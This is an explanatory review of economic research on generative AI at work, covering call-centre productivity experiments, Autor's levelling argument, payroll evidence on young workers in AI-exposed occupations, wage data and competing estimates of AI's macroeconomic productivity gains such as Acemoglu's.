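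Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare workers who had it with those still waiting. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became both faster and better, while the best and most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. The 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work* reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled workers, and suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the habits of the most able workers to the rest.

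### Autor's case for rebuilding middle-class jobs

These results supported what economists call levelling, the idea that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, narrowing the gap between them. In February 2024, Autor extended the idea to the whole labour market in an essay for the magazine Noema. Earlier computers had mostly made a minority of highly trained experts more valuable. He argued that AI could give people with less training some of the experts' judgement, so that they could take on better-paid work. His example was the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. He presented this as a possibility that depended on people using AI well, not as a forecast.

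Autor's optimism in 2015 relied on computers being bad at judgement, but by 2024 he was optimistic partly because they had become better at it.

The experiments support his argument only indirectly, because they compared stronger and weaker workers in the same job. A call-centre novice who catches up with a veteran is not doing the work of a better-paid profession, and a nurse needs some medical training to notice when an AI system's diagnosis is wrong. AI could also narrow pay gaps by lowering pay at the top. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in 2023 that AI would let more people into skilled jobs and reduce inequality partly by shrinking the wage premium for skill. Orrell and Veldran also cite a study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, in which ChatGPT disproportionately affected the top freelance writers on a large online platform.

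Steele (2024), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Employment?*, took the call-centre result as support for Autor's view, but she also simulated pay under several assumptions about who would benefit from AI. Inequality rose even under the mildest assumptions, and it rose most when the best-paid quarter of workers took most of the gains in their sector. These results are a warning rather than a measurement, because the assumptions largely determine them.

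### Whether levelling has lasted

In the most recent large field experiment, the weakest workers again gained most. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave a random selection of its online customer-service staff an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Staff with the assistant worked faster and received better ratings from customers. But customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, so the assistant improved how staff handled conversations more than how well they solved problems.

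The ratings of the top fifth of staff fell, and more of their customers came back for further help. They handle several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted routines that already worked. In the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, the best workers lost only a little quality, so decline among the best workers accounted for more of the narrowing performance gap at Alibaba than in that study.

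Other research suggests that AI may not narrow the gap between novices and experts. Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who caution that generative AI may favour experienced workers when it complements what they already know. They also cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others in which performance could fall when people used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. Novices are less likely than experts to notice when this happens.

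All three field and laboratory results above come from chat assistants, and even the Alibaba team tested one the company had built in 2023. A person using a chat assistant still writes to the customer and can borrow better wording. AI agents carry out a whole task and return the result, so the person instead decides what to ask for and checks what comes back, and both may take more expertise than the task itself. Noy and Zhang raised a version of this problem in 2023, when they wondered whether companies would produce advertising with one senior manager directing ChatGPT or with ten juniors writing prompts and editing.

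These experiments give reasonably good evidence that AI assistants narrow the productivity gap between novices and experienced workers in short, standardised tasks, but they leave open whether agents do the same. Employment among young workers in exposed occupations fell after 2022, which is a reason to doubt that employers always want more novices when AI makes them more productive.

### Which tasks remain

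In their lecture *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson offered a different way to think about exposure, based on the expertise a job requires. They compared crossing guards, whose median earnings are $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but almost anyone could quickly learn to be a crossing guard, while few people are qualified to be air traffic controllers.

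In their model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the difficult tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls. Pay can therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another with identical exposure.

Their main example compares bookkeeping clerks, whom Frey and Osborne rated 98% automatable, with inventory clerks. Computers took over much of the bookkeeping clerks' basic record-keeping and left the problem-solving. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert work, such as checking stock against specifications, and left counting and shelving.

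| | US workers, 1980 | US workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by vocabulary, assuming that descriptions of expert tasks use rare words specific to a field. Across 303 occupations, inflation-adjusted pay rose in relative terms and employment fell where automation had removed the less expert tasks, and the reverse happened where it had removed the expert ones.

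Autor and Thompson acknowledge that computers may instead have made bookkeepers so productive that businesses needed fewer of them, whatever their qualifications. Growth in warehouses and online shopping may also have created many of the inventory jobs. The pattern across hundreds of occupations is harder to explain in these ways, but the whole pattern predates language models.

Their result complicates Autor's hope for the middle class. If AI takes over the expert part of a profession, people from worse-paid jobs can enter it, but it will pay less than it used to. Thompson's example, in an account by MIT Sloan, is the taxi driver, whose knowledge of local streets was once an advantage. Whether the change is good for workers on balance depends on which jobs the newcomers came from. The MIT (2026) slides for a spring course in labour economics include a related question for students, whether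 there is such a thing as "good exposure".

### What the scores cannot predict

An exposure score may correctly measure what AI can do without predicting what will happen to the job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that AI is now routine in medical imaging, with more than 500 products cleared for use in the US, and that radiologists are in short supply. An ageing population needs more scans. Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and sign the reports, and hospitals have not separated those tasks from the job.

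The scores also leave out how customers respond to lower prices. Noy and Zhang thought that demand for programming might grow enormously but were less sure about advertising, even though the two kinds of work could have the same exposure score.

Finally, the scores come from lists of tasks that people already do. Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller found in a 2026 paper, which the MIT Stone Center summarised in *What makes new work different from more work?*, that people doing new kinds of work earn a premium because few others yet have the expertise for it.

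## Employment data since ChatGPT

By mid-2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, economists had enough data to check whether employment had changed in the occupations with the highest AI exposure scores. Most agree that total employment in those occupations has held up, but that young people's employment there has weakened. They disagree about how much of that weakening is due to AI, mainly because they differ on which workers or firms to compare.

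### Payroll records of young workers

The dispute centres on *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. *Canaries* follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Eloundou and her co-authors, then tracks employment in each group by age.

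Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's current headline figure is the resulting 19% decline in the exposed groups relative to the other three. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Part of the 19% gap comes from growth in the comparison group. When a graduate can't get a programming job and becomes a care worker instead, employment is lower in the exposed jobs and higher in the comparison group, and both changes widen the gap. The 11% fall is therefore a better guide than the 19% to how many exposed jobs young people have lost.

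A gap this large can be almost invisible in national totals. The table applies the study's approximate proportions and growth rates to an imaginary economy of 100,000 workers.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed jobs | 4,000 | 3,560 | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 3,000 | 3,300 | +10% |
| Aged 26 and over | 93,000 | 98,580 | +6% |
| All workers | 100,000 | 105,440 | +5.4% |

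If the first group had also grown by 10%, it would have 840 more workers, and total employment would have risen by 6.3% instead of 5.4%. Few people would notice that difference over three and a half years. If employers had filled those 840 posts with people over 25, total employment would also have risen by 6.3%, and employment of older workers would be only 0.9% higher than it is.

In the ADP data, total employment rose by about 6% and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors concluded that there was no sign of widespread job displacement. They also found that the gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not from young people leaving or losing the most exposed jobs more often than before.

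### From 13% to 19%

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in August 2025, put the relative decline at 13%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the figure to 16% in November and to 19% in the August 2026 revision. The first two figures were calculated differently from the third, so the three don't necessarily show a steady worsening.

The earlier estimates compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a struggling retailer cut every kind of job by a tenth, the estimate didn't change, because the cut affected both groups equally. The 19% comes from the simple comparison described above, which doesn't make this adjustment. By that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points, not six, in about a year.

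The team prefers the simple comparison because it needs no modelling choices. It does less to rule out other explanations, however, since a bad year for the kind of firm that employs many young programmers would count towards the gap. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed more than the simple comparison did when the team improved its matching of job titles to occupations.

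### Other possible causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, argued that hiring in occupations exposed to AI had started to fall after rates began to rise and before ChatGPT appeared.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates were a poor explanation for a decline concentrated among new entrants. In the August revision they added a measure of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. This barely changed the estimated fall in young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth, which went from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The test is not decisive, because the measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries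 that make goods, such as construction. The timing is better evidence against the interest rate explanation, as the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

Over-hiring is another possible explanation. Demand for office and software workers boomed during the pandemic, and firms may have been correcting for hiring too many. Using a sample that starts in 2018, the Stanford team found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had returned relative employment to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. A correction should have stopped at about the old level, so over-hiring can explain the decline before ChatGPT much better than the decline after it.

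Studies that extrapolate an old trend are more vulnerable to this objection. In November 2026 researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would imply (reported in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers named interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

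Tax changes could also have hurt software jobs. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. If this were the main cause, the gap should shrink when computer occupations are left out, but it barely changes. Leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap has grown since then.

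The evidence on offshoring is less direct, because US payroll records do not include workers hired abroad. But jobs that people can do from home are the easiest to move overseas, so economists can test whether the decline is limited to those jobs. Employment of young people also fell in AI-exposed jobs that must be done in person, such as bank teller and receptionist.

Remote work might still matter because juniors learn less when their colleagues are at home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors copied this method as closely as they could with payroll data, the link survived. Lambert and Schindler define juniors by role, while Brynjolfsson's team defines them by age, and neither team has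 shown that its definition is the right one.

Differences in education are the most serious problem for the Stanford result. Exposed occupations have a far higher share of graduates, who make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the 18-point decline to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same comparison reduces the decline from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figures are closer to the truth. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

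The best evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic publishes estimates of whether Claude users hand over a task or work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation of such use. The effect shrinks steadily with age. Interest rates and over-hiring would not obviously produce that pattern. However, Claude itself sorts the conversations, and its users are not typical of all workers.

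### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

The evidence so far doesn't show which employers use AI. If AI is causing junior jobs to disappear, the losses should occur mainly at employers that have adopted it.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) examined whether chatbots had reduced early-career jobs in Denmark, by linking surveys to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. The late 2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, software development and teaching. Early-career jobs had declined in several of these occupations, much as in the US. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut early-career jobs more than other workplaces.

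Their estimate is precise enough to limit how much AI could have contributed to the fall in early-career workers' share of employment. That share, originally about 8%, fell by roughly 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots made up about 43% of the total, and the data rule out an effect at those workplaces larger than about 0.33 points. Adoption could therefore account for at most about 0.14 points (43% of 0.33), or about a quarter of the fall.

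Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average changes of more than 2% either way. They found no effect even among people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day. The one difference they found was that chatbot users changed occupations more often, and those who did had faster pay growth than other Danish workers. That fits Autor's hope that AI would open better jobs to people without the usual expertise, although ambitious people may be more likely both to use chatbots and to change jobs.

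The Danish method would miss a company that hasn't adopted AI but has stopped hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. Such a company would be in the comparison group, so its hiring freeze wouldn't be counted as an effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes of this kind as a possible explanation for the national decline. Their data also end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

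In the US, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found the opposite using résumé data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate generative AI into its operations. Junior employment at adopters then fell sharply relative to other firms because adopters slowed their hiring, while senior employment hardly changed.

Different definitions of adoption probably explain some of the contradiction. Hiring a specialist to build AI into the business is a bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even where employers combined encouragement with company chatbots and training. They also doubt that job advertisements show which firms use the tools. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also differ from others in ways that affect junior hiring, for example by having expanded too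 fast in 2021.

A third study found that customers of the expense-management company Ramp increased employment by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites it as evidence against job losses. But technology firms are overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and growing companies may be quicker to buy AI. As with robots, adopters may also grow at the expense of their rivals.

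Studies of job advertisements also give different results for exposure to AI and adoption of it. Dallas Fed researchers reported in September 2026 that Texas firms which had mostly advertised for AI-exposed occupations before ChatGPT had cut their postings by 8–9% by early 2026. Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber of the Federal Reserve Board found no sign that firms which adopted AI had reduced their postings.

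### The national picture

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, asks more broadly whether the mix of occupations across the whole economy is changing unusually fast. Its researchers described their first results, covering the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The mix had changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the acceleration began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely moved, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

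The Lab has updated the analysis regularly. On 14 October 2026 it again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Yale researchers wrote that their method would detect a house burning down but could miss "a small fire starting on the stove". The result is good evidence against large general job losses but weak evidence about young workers, because the whole decline in the imaginary economy above involves fewer than one worker in a hundred.

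National surveys also give reason to doubt the size of the Stanford estimate. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors repeated their comparison using the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, they found a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The survey estimate was not statistically different from zero.

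The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew strongly in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the disagreement. The team advises against extrapolating its figures to the whole economy. The survey results suggest that the decline is real in white-collar industries but much smaller or absent elsewhere.

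The evidence on recent graduates is mixed. According to the SIEPR brief, their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied June to August 2026, when the first class to graduate into widespread workplace use of AI was looking for work. They found no unusual rise in unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They still found no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not searching, although this added nearly two points to the rate.

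The Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found worse outcomes for graduates with the most exposed majors. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. These findings can be reconciled with those of Fairlie and Wu, who studied unemployment among graduates in general, because unemployment figures don't count a computer science graduate who works in a shop.

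### Pay in exposed sectors

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026), Davis found that pay had risen in the sectors most exposed to AI even though employment there had fallen. If AI were simply replacing workers, one would expect both to fall. Since late 2022, employment had fallen by 1% in the most exposed tenth of sectors and risen by about 2.5% nationally. Average weekly wages, not adjusted for inflation, had risen by 8.5% in those sectors and 7.5% nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5% and wages rose by 16.7%.

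Davis explains this with the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation earn more than new ones. The median premium is 40%, but it is under 10% for fast-food cooks and over 100% for lawyers. Among occupations with no premium, wages grew slightly more slowly in those more exposed to AI. At the median premium, wage growth had no clear relationship with exposure, and at very high premiums, wages grew slightly faster in the more exposed occupations. Davis infers that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what new workers know, and makes experience more valuable.

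Part of this pattern may come from changes in who is employed. When a law firm stops hiring juniors, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise, and the increase is largest where seniors earn far more than juniors. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to avoid this problem by following people who stayed at the same firm. Among them, base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits showed no obvious relationship with exposure. These data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs, so it is still unclear who has gained in pay.

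### How economists read the evidence in late 2026

The SIEPR brief is close to the middle of academic opinion. It argues that AI's effect on total employment is probably small, but that AI may be part of the reason graduates are struggling. It also argues that AI is unlikely to have caused the drop in junior hiring around 2022, when the models were weak and few firms used them, but is a more plausible cause from 2024. That is also when the decline becomes notable in the Stanford team's estimates with extra controls.

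Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are more inclined to suspect that AI is affecting employment, but they present their findings as early warnings rather than proof that AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard think firms are still reorganising work and that the effects may take time to reach pay and employment.

Others expect larger effects later, which present data can do little to rule out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that business economists at Goldman Sachs think the wave of AI layoffs is delayed and expect the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last one more year. The labour economist Guy Berger expects serious disruption within and between occupations over years and probably decades. But Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass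 unemployment.

Economists who blame AI for the decline in employment among young workers would have reason to reconsider if the gap closed while companies used more AI. The same is true if complete national records, with every employee's age and occupation, showed that the missing young workers had found similar jobs at firms outside ADP's sample.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics would come from repeating the Danish study with data from 2025 and 2026 and finding that firms that adopted AI cut junior jobs while similar firms did not. A decline in employment that spread to experienced workers in exposed occupations would also count against them, since remote work and lost schooling mainly affect the young. So would unemployment rising faster in exposed occupations than in others. Since 2022 it has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 in the least exposed.

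Goldman's forecast will be testable by the end of 2027. Berger's will take much longer to test, because he defines persistent mass unemployment as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and longer-lasting.

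## How much AI raises productivity: small and large estimates

Firms can use AI to produce more without cutting jobs, so the mixed evidence on employment doesn't settle how much AI adds to output. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts for the next decade that range from 0.1% to 30% extra growth a year. The highest figures come from models in which machines do nearly all work, including research. Many of the lower ones come from economists who agree on the method of calculation but disagree about the inputs.

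### The argument before ChatGPT

In the 2010s economists disagreed about why productivity was growing so slowly. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in 2012, and at length in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), that the great inventions were in the past. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water had transformed daily life, and each could do so only once. Computers had sped up productivity growth again, but only from about 1996 to 2004. To compare recent inventions with older ones, Gordon asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or running water and indoor toilets.

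Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson replied that the gains from AI were delayed. They regarded AI as a general-purpose technology, one that has uses across the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Firms have to reorganise around such a technology before it raises productivity. AI Frontiers estimates that this took 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers.

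They also argued that official statistics exaggerate the delay, because measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. They called this the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers each produce $1,000 of goods a day, and the firm then assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around new software. Daily sales fall to $90,000 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new procedures are an asset, as a new machine would be, but statisticians don't count them. When the ten go back to their old work and daily sales reach $115,000, statisticians attribute the whole rise to TFP, although part of it is a return on the uncounted asset.

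Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this correction to computer hardware and software. Corrected US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by only about a third of a percentage point a year between those dates, while annual growth in labour productivity had fallen from about 2.8% to 1.3%. Uncounted investment of this kind therefore explains only a small part of the slowdown.

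The J-curve is hard to test while productivity is low, because a technology that will raise it later can look the same in the data as one that never will. Brynjolfsson and Gordon nevertheless agreed on a test, betting $400 on whether US output per hour outside farming would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Brynjolfsson predicted that it would. Syverson (2026) still calls AI only "plausibly" the newest general-purpose technology, and treats the size and duration of any acceleration as open questions.

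### The formula behind most estimates

Suppose an economy spends $100 to produce its output, and $5 of that pays for tasks that AI can improve. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 10%, the economy can produce the same output for $99.50. It can use the 50 cents it saves to produce about 0.5% more. In general:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × percentage cost saving on those tasks

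This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten proved for industries in 1978. Firms will also rearrange the rest of their production when some tasks become cheaper, but the formula doesn't need to include this. In competitive markets, firms already arrange production so that the last dollar spent earns the same return everywhere, so small rearrangements gain almost nothing.

The approximation gets worse as the savings get larger. If AI cut costs by 90% on tasks that make up a fifth of all spending, the formula would give a productivity gain of 18%. The true gain would be 22% if firms kept using every task in the same proportions. It would be 58% if they kept spending the same amount on each task, and so used ten times as much of the tasks AI had made cheaper.

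### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, put published estimates into this formula for the US over ten years. The steps are:

1. **Exposed tasks: 19.9%.** He took exposure scores from Eloundou and her co-authors, choosing the version that GPT-4 had helped to code, and weighted each occupation by its share of total wages.
2. **Tasks worth handing to AI: 23% of those.** This comes from a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how many of the tasks open to computer vision a firm could profitably automate. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy.
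3. **Saving in labour costs: 27%.** This is the average of two experiments, the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing tasks and the 14% gain in the 2023 version of the call-centre study.
4. **Saving in total costs: 14.4%.** Wages are only a little over half of the cost in the industries concerned, and AI saves nothing on the rest.
5. **TFP gain: 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years**, or less than 0.07% a year.

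The two experiments in the third step used different measures, and a 14% rise in output per hour cuts the time a task takes by only about 12%. Converting both results to time saved gives an average of 26%, so the mismatch hardly matters. The second step is the weakest because Svanberg and her colleagues studied systems that recognise images, and a firm may find it much cheaper to adopt a chatbot than to build a camera system for one bakery or factory.

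Acemoglu presented 0.66% as an upper limit. The experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success. Other tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, depend on context and have no such measure. Under assumptions he called speculative, at most 73% of exposed tasks were easy and savings on the hard ones would be a quarter as large, which lowers the total to 0.53%.

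When he added the larger gains that an early trial found for programmers, or allowed for cheaper computer chips, the figure rose only to about 0.9%. GDP would grow by more than TFP because firms would also invest in equipment. He estimated that GDP would rise by 0.93–1.16% over the decade, or by up to 1.56% if firms invested as heavily as they had for earlier kinds of automation.

### Which input matters most

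The formula multiplies its inputs, so modest disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the result. The table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time and then all together, using illustrative alternative values.

| | Exposed tasks | Share worth automating | Saving in total costs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
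| More tasks exposed | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Larger savings per task | 19.9% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| More tasks worth automating | 19.9% | 80% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| All three changes | 40% | 80% | 28.8% | 9.2% |

Of the inputs to these estimates, the share of tasks worth automating makes the largest difference and has the least direct evidence behind it. For example, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that generative AI could substantially affect about 40% of US GDP. But it forecast a productivity gain of only 1.5% by 2035, because it assumed firms would adopt the technology slowly, spreading the benefits over several decades.

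OECD economists estimated AI's effect on productivity by combining the size of gains on each task, each industry's exposure to AI and the speed of adoption. The version in the OECD's 2026 report, as described by Conversable Economist, covers the G7 economies. With slow adoption, AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. If firms adopt AI as fast as people adopted mobile phones, and its abilities also expand, it would add up to 1.3 points. Labour productivity in these countries grew by 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023.

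In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's framework using their own reading of the same literature. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu's paper clearly influenced how economists make these estimates, but it did less to bring them to agreement on the size of the gains.

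The table below compares these results with two forecasts from 2023, one by the bank Goldman Sachs and one by the consultancy McKinsey. Acemoglu wrote his paper partly to question those forecasts.

| Forecast | What it measures | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu | US GDP | 0.09–0.16 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | US productivity and GDP to 2035 | about 0.15 |
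| OECD, slow adoption | G7 labour productivity | 0.2–0.4 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Productivity | 0.07–1.24 |
| OECD, fast adoption and better AI | G7 labour productivity | up to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | US productivity | 1.5 |
| McKinsey | GDP in advanced economies, including other automation | 1.5–3.4 |

Labour productivity rises by more than total factor productivity (TFP) when firms buy more equipment, so the estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Acemoglu's GDP figures are a fairer comparison with the OECD's figures, and the OECD's cautious scenario is roughly two to four times his central GDP estimate.

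### Objections and replies

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from Acemoglu's list of four ways AI could raise productivity: it can take over tasks from people, help people with the tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. His calculation covers only the first two. He left out improvements to automated tasks because generative AI affects different work from earlier machines. Leaving them out was reasonable for factory robots, but software is largely automated work, and AI can improve it.

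New products are a larger omission, because the formula counts only savings on things the economy already does. If AI translation lets a small manufacturer sell abroad for the first time, the money it saves on translators is a poor measure of the benefit. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. This supports the objection, though the executives perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed.

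Acemoglu replied that some new products do harm. He used an estimate that social media brings in about $53 per user a month but leaves people worse off by the equivalent of $19, because many would prefer that nobody used it. With speculative assumptions about how much AI would expand such activities, he showed that GDP could rise by 2% while welfare fell by 0.72%. This is a good reason not to equate GDP with well-being, but it doesn't support a low forecast for GDP, because harmful products count towards GDP too.

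Acemoglu also excluded faster scientific research, because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. That judgment looks weaker now. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) point to the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and to AI tools that speed up AI research itself. But a proof adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it to make something. In May 2026 AI Frontiers found no visible rise in US patents per researcher, though it noted that scientific work takes years to affect the data. Acemoglu's estimate of output in 2034 could therefore be nearly right even if he was wrong about research. If AI did most research, annual growth of 10% or more would become conceivable, but his formula was never meant for that case.

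His inputs are also dated. The exposure scores are from 2023, before AI agents could carry out long tasks. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms triple the efficiency of models every year, which compounds to a 27-fold gain in three years. Cheaper AI should make more tasks worth automating, although firms must also pay for data and engineering to adopt it.

Slow adoption is the best argument for Acemoglu's small estimate. Carollo and colleagues find that use is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI Frontiers reached a similar view in its May commentary and judged sceptics ahead "on points". A sceptic can accept that AI does far more now than it could in 2023 and still expect modest productivity gains over the decade if firms remain this slow to adopt it.

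Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. A draft from spring 2024 gave 0.71%, which AI Frontiers still quoted two years later, while the NBER version and the journal article both give 0.66%. He remained sceptical of large gains in the Clark Center's late 2025 poll. The paper's central claim, that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", was still the standard sceptical position when Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, contrasted it with Brynjolfsson's expectation of "massive productivity gains".

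### Productivity in late 2026

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is how much it would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the actual rise was about 0.9%. Quarterly figures are erratic, and the full-year rise of 2.1%, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a better guide. Jason Furman told a Chinese business news site that, by his calculation, growth has also averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ["Has AI really raised productivity?"]).

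Productivity growth is faster than in the 2010s, but most economists who have examined the increase attribute little of it to AI. Carollo and colleagues think it mostly predates generative AI, whose effect on productivity they call small so far. According to a separate Federal Reserve note (2026), financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, but output and employment data show only limited signs of broad change.

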